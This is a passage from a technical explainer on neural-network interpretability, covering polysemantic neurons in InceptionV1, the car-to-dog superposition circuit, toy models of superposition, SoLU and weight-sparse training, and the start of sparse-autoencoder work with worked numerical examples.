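Suppose that a neuron fires at 10 for both cats and cars, that two cats have a similarity of 1, and that a cat and a car have a similarity of 0. If the activations and the diversity term count equally, and the similarity is subtracted once for each image, two cats score 10 + 10 − 2 = 18. A cat and a car score 10 + 10 − 0 = 20, so the optimiser does better with one of each. But if the neuron fired at only 1 for a car, the mixed pair would score 11, and two cats would score higher. So the diversity term tends to bring out alternatives that strongly activate the neuron.

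Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that optimizing the images to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make them differ in unnatural ways.

### Could cats and cars have something in common?

Zoom In rejects the idea that 4e:55 detects one quality shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than some subtle common element. A face is an obvious candidate for a shared quality, since a car has headlights roughly where a cat has eyes, but the furry legs are especially hard to explain that way.

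AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, suggests a more direct test. If the neuron detected sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should excite it too. The site says researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars excite them, but it doesn't name the experiments. The test is a good one for sleekness, but it can rule out only one candidate property at a time, and someone has to think of that property first.

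The remaining possibility is that the neuron detects a single concept for which people have no word. High-low frequency detectors looked mysterious until somebody found the right description, and the same could happen here. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say they can't entirely rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together. That seems right, but it is a judgement about plausibility.

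Better evidence would come from how later layers use the activation of 4e:55. If they combine it with other neurons to tell cats from cars, and respond differently to each, the network is treating the two as different things. A shared concept becomes more likely if later layers respond to 4e:55 in the same way whichever is present. Finding separate inputs for cats and cars wouldn't settle the matter, because the dog-head neuron also has separate inputs for heads facing left and right.

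A neuron can detect a single feature even if later layers tell apart the objects that excite it. A curve detector helps with both clocks and cups, which later layers distinguish, but the tests with drawn curves showed that it detects one thing. The case for a mixture would be strong if later layers separated cats from cars and no artificial image of a supposed common element excited the neuron.

### Polysemantic or multifaceted?

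Many neurons respond to images that look very different but are related. Nguyen and his colleagues, who studied a version of AlexNet, call such neurons multifaceted. The glossary of Zoom In treats polysemantic neurons as a special case, in which the things that excite the neuron are unrelated.

| Neuron | What excites it | What the cases have in common |
|---|---|---|
| "bell pepper" output neuron | red, green and yellow peppers, alone or in groups | the kind of object |
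| "grocery store" output neuron | rows of produce, a cashier, the shop seen from the car park | the kind of place |
| 5a:9 | several types of ball | the kind of object |
| a hidden neuron in AlexNet | turtles, scuba divers, whales, sharks | being underwater |
| 4e:55 | cat faces, cat legs, fronts of cars | nothing that anyone has named |

We count the "grocery store" neuron as having one meaning because the people who built ImageNet gave all those photographs one label. Its place in this table doesn't depend on whether the photographs look alike. A shopfront looks nothing like a row of apples, and the network even classified some of the images optimised for "grocery store" as custard apples or figs first and grocery stores second. A hidden neuron has no label, so an observer has to decide whether its cases are related.

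The underwater neuron's classification depends on that decision. The neuron looked at first like a combination of a turtle and a scuba diver, which would make it polysemantic. After seeing the whales and sharks, Nguyen and his co-authors suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best, which would make it multifaceted. They also thought their method might have failed to separate the different kinds of image, and two other methods of tracing the neuron's response didn't settle the question. The neuron is the same under either description, so any count of the polysemantic neurons in a network depends partly on how good the person counting is at finding common themes.

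### Why the weights become hard to read

Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the study of circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight combines 25 possible connections between meanings. A chain of three such neurons has 125 possible paths.

A hypothetical neuron *P* fires at 1 for either wheels or snouts. It connects with a weight of 2 to a neuron *Q* in a higher layer, which responds to both cars and dogs. Two other neurons in the same layer as *P* fire at 1, one only for wheels and the other only for snouts. The table shows the sum that *Q* receives from all three.

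| Weight from wheel neuron | Weight from snout neuron | *Q*'s sum for a wheel | *Q*'s sum for a snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The weight from *P* to *Q* is 2 in every row. In the first row, both wheels and snouts excite *Q* through this weight. In the second, the snout neuron cancels its effect for snouts, so it matters only for wheels. In the third, it matters only for snouts. Nobody could distinguish these cases by looking only at the weight from *P* to *Q*.

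*Q*'s two meanings make its weights even harder to interpret. A wheel is evidence for a car but not for a dog, and *Q* gives the same output for both, so a later layer needs input from other neurons to distinguish them. To understand one weight, a researcher may have to understand much of the layer around it. This undermines much of the project's appeal, which was that researchers could read algorithms off individual weights, as the team had done with the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues thought people could still describe each case in which such a neuron fires and reason about its circuits to some extent.

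### What this does to claim 1

Neuron 4e:55 is compatible with the idea that features are directions. It does show that not every neuron is a pure feature, but Zoom In never claimed that every neuron was. If one neuron fires equally for cats and cars and another fires to the same degree for cars alone, subtracting the second from the first gives a direction that responds only to cats. The layer would then contain a cat feature, even though 4e:55 alone doesn't isolate it.

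Polysemantic neurons weaken the practical part of the claim, that people can rigorously study and understand features. If the pure features lie in other directions, researchers have to find those directions first, and in 2020 they had no general method for that. Zoom In says that networks "often" contain polysemantic neurons but gives no proportion, so it is hard to tell how much of a network the problem affects.

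*Zoom In* expresses the hope that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons in the first place. Work on unfolding has continued. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split a neuron into purer parts that add up exactly to its original activation.

### Training networks without polysemantic neurons

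Elhage and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried the training route in *Softmax Linear Units*. They worked with transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, where polysemantic neurons seemed especially common. They replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of a layer's values before activation. Softmax converts these values to positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. The activation leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over many neurons loses most of it.

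On its own, the change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a step called layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard spread, recovered the performance.

To measure the effect on interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated randomly chosen neurons, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each and asked whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

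The gain was smaller than these figures suggest, because rescaling also restores the faint patterns that SoLU suppressed. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with those words. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model was probably still representing features across many neurons, in activations too small to notice. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and others when it fires weakly.

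By 2023, the Anthropic researchers had concluded that this approach was "non-viable". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models could not spread a feature over several neurons at once, yet individual neurons still had several meanings.

They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which can only be on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different word. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right word.

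- If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among the other three. The penalty is 0 for A and ln 3 for the others, so the average is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. The average is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training lowers the penalty, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues limit the argument to models trained with this kind of penalty, such as language models.

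The example is also a harder case for claim 1 than 4e:55 is. The model has only one neuron, which gives the same output for A and B, so no direction represents A alone, as a pure feature would. In a real layer, other neurons may respond differently to A and B.

The question remained open outside Anthropic. *Unboxing the Black Box* calls it unsettled, citing one study in which making neurons less pure improved performance and another in which purer neurons were associated with greater capacity.

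In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. At each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to take part in unrelated computations.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. To close a string with the right quotation mark, one model used a neuron that detected an opening quote and another that distinguished single from double quotes. Those two neurons and the two attention channels that took input from them had 41 connections to the rest of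 the network, plausibly few enough for a researcher to examine each one. The circuit used nine of these connections.

The method reduced polysemanticity but didn't eliminate it. Some parts of the quotation circuit had a single meaning across the whole training data, but others didn't, and in harder tasks the models still spread concepts over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing may be useful to a network, or that much wider models might avoid it. A more immediate obstacle is that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce models at the frontier.

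Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether sparse training makes individual weights interpretable. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from zeroing it, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid no more than 25%.

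In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights reliably passed the test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. We would expect roughly this from the argument about 25 connections. But few single weights had much effect on the ordinary models' predictions, which also makes a rule harder to find and confirm. The test is fairly modest, because knowing when a weight matters is only part of knowing what it does. Even in the sparse models, at least five out of six nonzero weights failed it.

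## What did the car circuit show, and why was it called superposition?

Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, and we can't tell why by looking at it alone. Olah and colleagues found a possible explanation in a circuit that starts three layers earlier. The network first builds a neuron that seems to detect only cars, then spreads its signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this pattern superposition and suggested that polysemantic neurons form this way.

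### From a car neuron to dog neurons

The essay's figure shows seven neurons from three successive layers.

| Layer | Neurons in the figure | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4b | 237, 373, 491 | between them, windows, wheels and car bodies |
| mixed4c | 447 | cars |
| mixed4d | 241, 277, 417 | mainly dogs, but the car signal goes to them too |

Neuron 4c:447 responds to the parts of a car in their usual arrangement. Its weights from the mixed4b neurons form small grids, as the curve detectors' weights do. Windows excite the neuron at the top of its patch, and wheels excite it at the bottom.

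The car signal from 4c:447 goes to several neurons in mixed4d that seem mainly to do something else, in particular dog detectors. We might have expected mixed4d to have a separate car neuron that gets most of its input from 4c:447. Instead, the activations for cars and dogs overlap in the same neurons. This is close to the meaning of "superposition" in physics, where waves that meet add together.

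The evidence for this is the network's weights and images of what each neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues don't report removing the connections from 4c:447 to the dog neurons to see whether the network gets worse at recognising cars. They also don't measure how accurately anyone could recover the car signal from mixed4d. They call 4c:447 a pure neuron, but they don't apply the seven arguments they used for the curve detectors to it. If 4c:447 also responds weakly to dogs, the mixing began earlier than they thought.

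Mixed4d must keep some information about cars, because 4e:55, a neuron in mixed4e, responds to the fronts of cars, and each module takes its input only from the one before it. But that information could have travelled through neurons in mixed4d other than the dog neurons. A direct test would be to set the weights from 4c:447 to the dog neurons to zero and see whether 4e:55 still responds to cars.

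### Storing a car in dog neurons

Olah and colleagues thought that superposition saved neurons for more important tasks. They wrote that a later layer can accurately recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't occur together. The car feature must also be recoverable for the network to have stored it.

Here is an invented example of how this could work. A layer has three neurons, with activations *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and has to store four features: a dog's ear, a dog's snout, dog fur and a car. Each dog feature sets its own neuron to 1, and a car sets all three neurons to 0.6. When two features are present, their activations add. Two neurons in the next layer read the results:

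car reading = ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ − 1)

ear reading = ReLU(*a*₁ − ½*a*₂ − ½*a*₃)

| In the image | *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ | Car reading | Ear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ear | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| car | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| ear and snout | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ear and car | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, the next layer can tell all four apart, although there are only three neurons. But an ear and a snout together produce a false car reading, stronger than the one a real car produces, and halve the ear reading. When an ear and a car are both present, the ear reading is right but the car reading is more than twice what it should be.

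No other weights would get rid of the false cars. The three pairs of dog features average to about (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), and a car, at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), lies between that point and an empty image at (0, 0, 0). If a neuron's sum before ReLU is zero or less at several points, it is also zero or less at any point between them, including their average. So a neuron that outputs zero for an empty image and for every pair of dog features must also output zero for a car.

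If a car produced a stronger signal, setting all three neurons to 1, the next layer could subtract 2 instead of 1 and get a reading of 1 for a car and 0 for any pair of dog features. But an ear, a snout and fur together would then be indistinguishable from a car, and most pictures of dogs contain all three.

It is therefore not quite enough that cars and dogs don't occur together. The dog features that share neurons with the car must also rarely occur together, or other neurons must cancel the false car detections. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads would be a good choice, since one head can't face both ways. The essay gives too little detail about the three mixed4d neurons to show whether the network does anything like this.

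### Almost orthogonal directions

In the example, the car's direction makes an angle of about 55 degrees with each dog neuron's axis. The cosine of this angle, 0.58, measures how much the two directions overlap. It would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were orthogonal (at right angles). Spreading the car evenly over more neurons reduces its overlap with each one. With *k* neurons the cosine is 1/√*k*, so with 100 neurons it would be 0.1.

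Olah and colleagues mention the general fact behind this in a footnote. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually orthogonal directions, but if we allow a small, fixed amount of overlap, the number of almost orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. A layer of 528 neurons, such as mixed4d, could therefore in principle have room for far more than 528 features.

Even when there is room for the directions, the network can use them only if few features are active at a time, a condition researchers call sparsity. Suppose that 100 other features are active at once, each at strength 1, and that each overlaps by 0.1 with the direction we want to read, with a positive or negative sign at random. The overlaps partly cancel, but their total is typically around 0.1 × √100 = 1 in size, which is as large as the signal from the feature itself.

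Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, give a rough idea of the limit. Elhage and colleagues used them to argue that when each feature is present with a fixed probability *p*, the number of features a layer can store grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions. The most features it can store per dimension is roughly proportional to

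1 / (*p* × ln(1/*p*))

If features become ten times rarer, appearing in 1 input in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, this limit rises by a factor of about 6.7. However, the number of features doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the layer, though the footnote might suggest that it does.

### What the toy models showed

In 2020, superposition was a proposed explanation of a few weights and images. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would ever produce it, so they trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input *x* was a list of *n* features. A feature was absent, with a value of 0, most of the time, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then rebuild it:

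*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of the table *W* is the direction that stores one feature, and *W*ᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* measure how much each pair of directions overlaps. Training adjusted *W* and the biases *b* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x*′. The researchers weighted some features more heavily in this error because some features would also be more useful than others to a real network.

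The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature and drop the second, or it can store them in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. In the second arrangement, it reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If only the second feature is present, with a value of 1, then *h* is −1 and the readings are correctly 0 and 1. If both features have a value of 1, then *h* is 0 and both readings are 0 when they should be 1.

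When the two features are equally important and each is present with probability *p*, dropping the second feature and always outputting its average value gives an average error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are present, and the average error is *p*²/3.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error if the network drops one | Error if they share |
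|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when each feature is present less than about 57% of the time. At 1%, it reduces the error about a hundredfold.

The trained networks followed this pattern. A network with two dimensions and five features that were always present stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found similar results with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20.

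This result depends on ReLU. Without it, an overlap in either direction adds to the error, and a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU turns negative outputs into zero, so a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is present. A negative bias can also push small positive outputs below zero, so that ReLU removes them too.

The change from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension was abrupt, and the researchers compared it to a phase change, such as ice melting. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the case of two features exactly, leaving out the biases, and found another arrangement, in which the network stores both features in the same direction with about equal strength and can no longer tell them apart. This could be the best solution when both features were common and important. Researchers from several other groups, including OpenAI and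 Redwood Research, reproduced the basic results, although Redwood found that the boundaries between the phases depended heavily on the activation function.

Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each feature in an opposite pair scores ½. In the invented example, the car would score about 0.52 and each dog feature about 0.74. In trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions such as ½ for pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons. The researchers thought there was a good chance that this neat geometry was at least partly a quirk of their toy model.

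The car circuit has to do more than store features, because later layers compute with them. Toy Models of Superposition (2022) tested whether networks can compute in superposition by training them to output the absolute value of each feature. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so the 40 neurons in these networks could cover only 20 of the 100 features. When features were common, each neuron worked on a single feature. As features became rarer, a few neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did. At intermediate levels of rarity, the same network contained both pure and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does.

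Many of the mixed neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights, which is what a dog detector that also carries a car signal would look like. One pair of neurons shows how this can work. Ignoring signs, the first neuron stores one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of ½, and the next layer reads them with weights of ½ and 2. If we call the features snout and car, the readings are

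½ × (2 × snout + ½ × car) = snout + ¼ × car

2 × (2 × snout + ½ × car) = 4 × snout + car

A car barely changes the snout reading, but a snout produces a large false car reading. The second neuron prevents this by inhibiting the car reading when a snout is present. The network thus keeps its main feature, the snout, mostly accurate and uses a little extra capacity to keep the car reading usable.

The toy networks also mixed features in a way that fits the car circuit fairly well. Features that never occurred together in training tended to overlap, while features that often did tended to have orthogonal directions where there was room. We would therefore expect a network to mix cars with dogs but keep snouts and ears apart. However, the toy networks tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, which a single neuron can't do after ReLU because its activation can't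 be negative.

InceptionV1 also has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Their toy networks mixed rare features more than common ones, which gives this explanation some support, but later layers also differ from early ones in many other ways.

The toy networks also became easier to fool as superposition formed. Small changes to many features can add up through the overlaps and distort an important one. When the researchers looked for the most damaging small changes, networks with superposition were more than three times as vulnerable as those without it. Superposition might help explain why real networks react to changes that people can't see, but the researchers hesitated to say how much, because there are other good explanations.

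### Is the mixing deliberate?

Olah and colleagues concluded from the car circuit that polysemantic neurons are, "in some sense, deliberate", because InceptionV1 had a pure car neuron and then mixed cars with other features in the next layer. They contrasted this with an imagined network in which detecting cars and detecting dogs were so deeply intertwined that polysemantic neurons would be hard to avoid.

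This is a good argument that the network could separate cars from dogs, provided that 4c:447 is as pure as it looks. But it doesn't show that mixing them was useful. Training has no intentions, so "deliberate" presumably means that training favours the mixing because it reduces the network's error. A mixture could also form by chance and remain because nothing in training removes it.

The toy models support the idea that mixing is useful. Elhage and colleagues could easily remove superposition by penalizing activations, but the networks then made larger errors. If mixing had been an accident with no benefit, removing it should have barely increased the errors.

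However, the toy networks had too few dimensions for their features by design. Nobody knows how many features mixed4d could use. It has 528 neurons, 16 more than mixed4c, where cars had their own neuron. A shortage of neurons could explain the difference only if mixed4d has more features worth a neuron, or if cars matter less there. Either is plausible, since later layers have to distinguish more specific things, but Zoom In offers no evidence for it.

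Lecomte and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival explanation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had an orthogonal direction, yet some neurons still became polysemantic. Because the weights are random before training, two features may start out closest to the same neuron by chance. Training can then strengthen both connections. Noise, or a penalty that pushes a network towards using few neurons for each feature, can keep both features on that neuron.

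Features could easily end up sharing neurons by chance. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We would expect about five pairs to do so, even though about 900 neurons would have no feature. Training might separate some of these pairs, but a network can contain polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

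The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing | If the random start causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Add many neurons but no new features | mixing should nearly disappear | mixing should become rarer but persist |
| Retrain from new random weights | features that rarely occur together should tend to share again | most of the pairings should change |
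| Separate the features without adding neurons | error should rise, because other features lose space | error should hardly change |

The first experiment is hard to interpret in a real network because a wider layer may start to represent rare features that the narrower one had dropped. Widening the layer may therefore never provide enough neurons for all the features. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear in large enough networks.

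Some evidence from toy networks suggests that the starting weights help determine whether neurons become polysemantic. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer describe networks with enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity entirely. Polysemantic neurons still tended to appear, but changing the starting weights and the training method made the networks monosemantic, with one feature per neuron. In at least some cases, this did not seem to hurt performance.

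Chance explains the car circuit less well than it explains a neuron like 4e:55. Lecomte and colleagues describe an accident that puts several features on one neuron, but the car circuit spreads one feature over several neurons. Both explanations could be true of the same network, with some neurons mixed because there are too few neurons for the features and others because of how training began. The car circuit shows that a network can mix a feature with others after separating it, but one circuit isn't enough to explain why polysemantic neurons form in general.

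### Evidence from language models

Recent studies have often found apparent mixing in language models, but its cause is harder to determine. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each class of text in a dataset, the researchers took the 30% of neurons with the highest activations, then measured how much these groups overlapped. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the overlap was more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected for groups chosen at random.

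So the same neurons respond strongly to both classes, but they may not be detecting unrelated things. Positive and negative reviews are both about films, so a neuron that detects only actors or only plots would be in both groups. The result also doesn't show whether the model had too few neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* lists another possible cause: language models often split words into fragments, and the same fragment can belong to words with different meanings.

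A related problem is that one word can have several meanings. A neuron may fire for "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in another about money. Someone who labels the sentences by meaning would count two concepts, although the neuron may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition don't distinguish this case from a neuron that responds to unrelated features, and that earlier studies hadn't checked whether the inputs that excite a neuron share a word. If many do, these measures overstate how much models mix unrelated features. This problem doesn't affect the car circuit, since photographs of cars and dogs don't share a word, but it matters when language models are used as evidence for the general claim.

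According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, polysemantic responses alone don't show where the mixing comes from. To show superposition, researchers also have to find the features' directions, show that these are not orthogonal, and recover the features with a stated method. A list of labelled neurons doesn't do any of this. The strongest evidence would be recovering more features than the layer has dimensions.

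By this standard, the car circuit is promising but doesn't demonstrate superposition. It has one car feature and several dog neurons in a layer of 528 neurons. Showing that the layer holds more features than neurons would require finding at least 529 features, though fewer would be enough to show that cars and dogs overlap.

### How the word changed its meaning

Olah and his co-authors introduced "superposition" to the study of circuits, but other researchers had already used the word for something similar in neural networks. The earliest use that Elhage and colleagues know of is by Arora and colleagues, who studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. They suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings might be a superposition of the embeddings for each meaning. For example, if "bank" had two meanings, its list might be

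bank = 0.7 × (bank of a river) + 0.7 × (bank for money)

Arora and colleagues extended the idea to a large set of basic topics, only a few of which apply to any one word. Gabriel Goh, who later co-wrote Zoom In, explored it for other kinds of embeddings. When Elhage and colleagues described the idea's history in the first version of their 2022 paper, they traced it to polysemantic neurons and left out this earlier work. They credited the work in a later version.

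Cheung and colleagues also used the word "superposition", for storing several complete models in one set of weights. They wanted to stop networks from forgetting an old task when they learned a new one. According to Black and colleagues, neuroscientists usually use the term "mixed selectivity" for what interpretability researchers call polysemanticity.

Zoom In (2020) describes superposition as something a circuit does between one layer and the next. The network represents a car feature in a single neuron, then spreads it over several neurons that mainly do something else. Olah and colleagues listed superposition among their circuit motifs, which are patterns that recur in many circuits. They only presumed that its purpose was to fit in more features.

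By 2022, that presumed purpose had become the definition. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Their definition doesn't mention circuits or a pure neuron in an earlier layer, and it applies even where there are no meaningful neurons to mix, as in word embeddings.

This makes superposition different from polysemanticity, which is about what a single neuron responds to. Suppose that a layer without ReLU has two neurons and stores two features in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both features change both neurons, so neither neuron is pure. But the directions are orthogonal, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If both features are present at strength 1, the activations are (1.4, 0.2), and the dot products recover each feature exactly:

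1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1

There are two features and two dimensions, so there is no superposition in the 2022 sense. It is less clear whether this is superposition in the 2020 sense, since the network does spread each feature over neurons that also represent another feature.

| Case | Polysemantic neurons? | More features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| each feature has its own neuron | no | no |
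| two features in orthogonal directions, spread over two neurons | yes | no |
| two features share a neuron by accident while others are idle | yes | no |
| three dog features and a car in three neurons | yes | yes |
| the car circuit in InceptionV1 | yes | unknown |

In a layer where neurons are meaningful units, superposition implies polysemanticity, because there are more features than neurons and not every feature can have its own neuron. Polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition, as the second and third rows show.

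An older term, "distributed representation", has a similar ambiguity. Elhage and colleagues give the example of 16 items that combine four shapes with four colours. A network could use 16 neurons, one for each item, or eight, four for the shapes and four for the colours. It could also use only four on-off neurons, which have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. People have called both smaller codes distributed. The eight-neuron code uses fewer neurons than items by treating shape and colour as separate features. The four-neuron code also stores more items than it has neurons, but it breaks down if two items appear at once, much as the invented dog neurons do when they fire together.

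The distinction affects how researchers would look for the features in a polysemantic layer. If the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, there are at most as many features as neurons, and rotating the axes would separate them all. If the layer is in superposition in the 2022 sense, it has more features than axes, so no rotation can separate them all. Researchers would then have to find more directions than there are neurons and work out which few of them are active in a given image.

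## Did later methods find the features hidden in InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons?

Training a sparse autoencoder is one way to find more directions than a layer has neurons. The method first proved useful on language models, and two researchers applied it to InceptionV1 in 2024 and 2025.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that turns each list of activations *x* into a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

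*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Its direction *d*ᵢ and the constant *b* are the same for every image, but its activation *f*ᵢ(*x*) depends on the image.

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, subtracts *b* from *x*, multiplies the result by a table of weights, adds a bias for each latent and applies ReLU. This gives the latents' activations. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its activation and adds everything up to get a reconstruction, *x*′. Training adjusts both halves to make this total as small as possible:

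squared difference between *x* and *x*′ + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. Each direction is fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The penalty provides a rule for choosing directions, which Olah and colleagues lacked in 2020. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that fires for cats and cars and another that fires for dogs and cars. One possible dictionary has two latents, one along each neuron's axis. Another adds a third latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71).

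| In the image | Neuron activations | Sum of latent activations, two latents | Sum of latent activations, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| car | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three images exactly, but the penalty favours the second because a single car latent at 1.41 adds less to the penalty than two latents at 1. The encoder can also compute the second dictionary's latents. If the neurons' activations are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the car latent is ReLU(1.41 × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)) and the cat latent is ReLU(*a*₁ − *a*₂).

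The rule works only if the features rarely occur together. A photo of a cat and a dog would also produce (1, 1), and the autoencoder would wrongly detect a car.

The penalty also makes activations too small. For the car, the total is (1.41 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest when *f* is 1.41 − *λ*/2. If *λ* is 0.2, the car latent fires at 1.31 instead of 1.41, and a latent that should fire at less than 0.1 doesn't fire at all. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) mentions this suppression of weaker features as a flaw of early sparse autoencoders. A later design, the top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input. In both designs, someone still has to choose the sparsity and the number of latents.

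Mathematicians had older, more powerful methods for finding such dictionaries, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the network itself has no way to extract. An encoder does about as much computation as one layer of a network, so a later layer could plausibly extract any feature the encoder can.

In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on a small language model with 512 neurons. One of them then scored how interpretable latents and neurons were, without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activations. They considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, which meant the scorer couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the latent fires.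 No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. In 2024 Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model.

Bricken and colleagues opened their paper with InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and car fronts as an example of polysemanticity, but their experiments were all on language models. They did not show whether their method would work on InceptionV1 itself.

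### New curve detectors in the early layers

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, by Liv Gorton, addresses this question in the same five layers as the 2020 catalogue of neurons. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and barely activate the network. Her dictionaries had twice as many latents as neurons for conv2d0, four times as many for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b. In the last two layers, she used only one of the branches, which are sets of filters that run side by side in each module. She also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 had a small error in one step that changed the network's behaviour considerably, and she corrected it so that her results would apply to the original.

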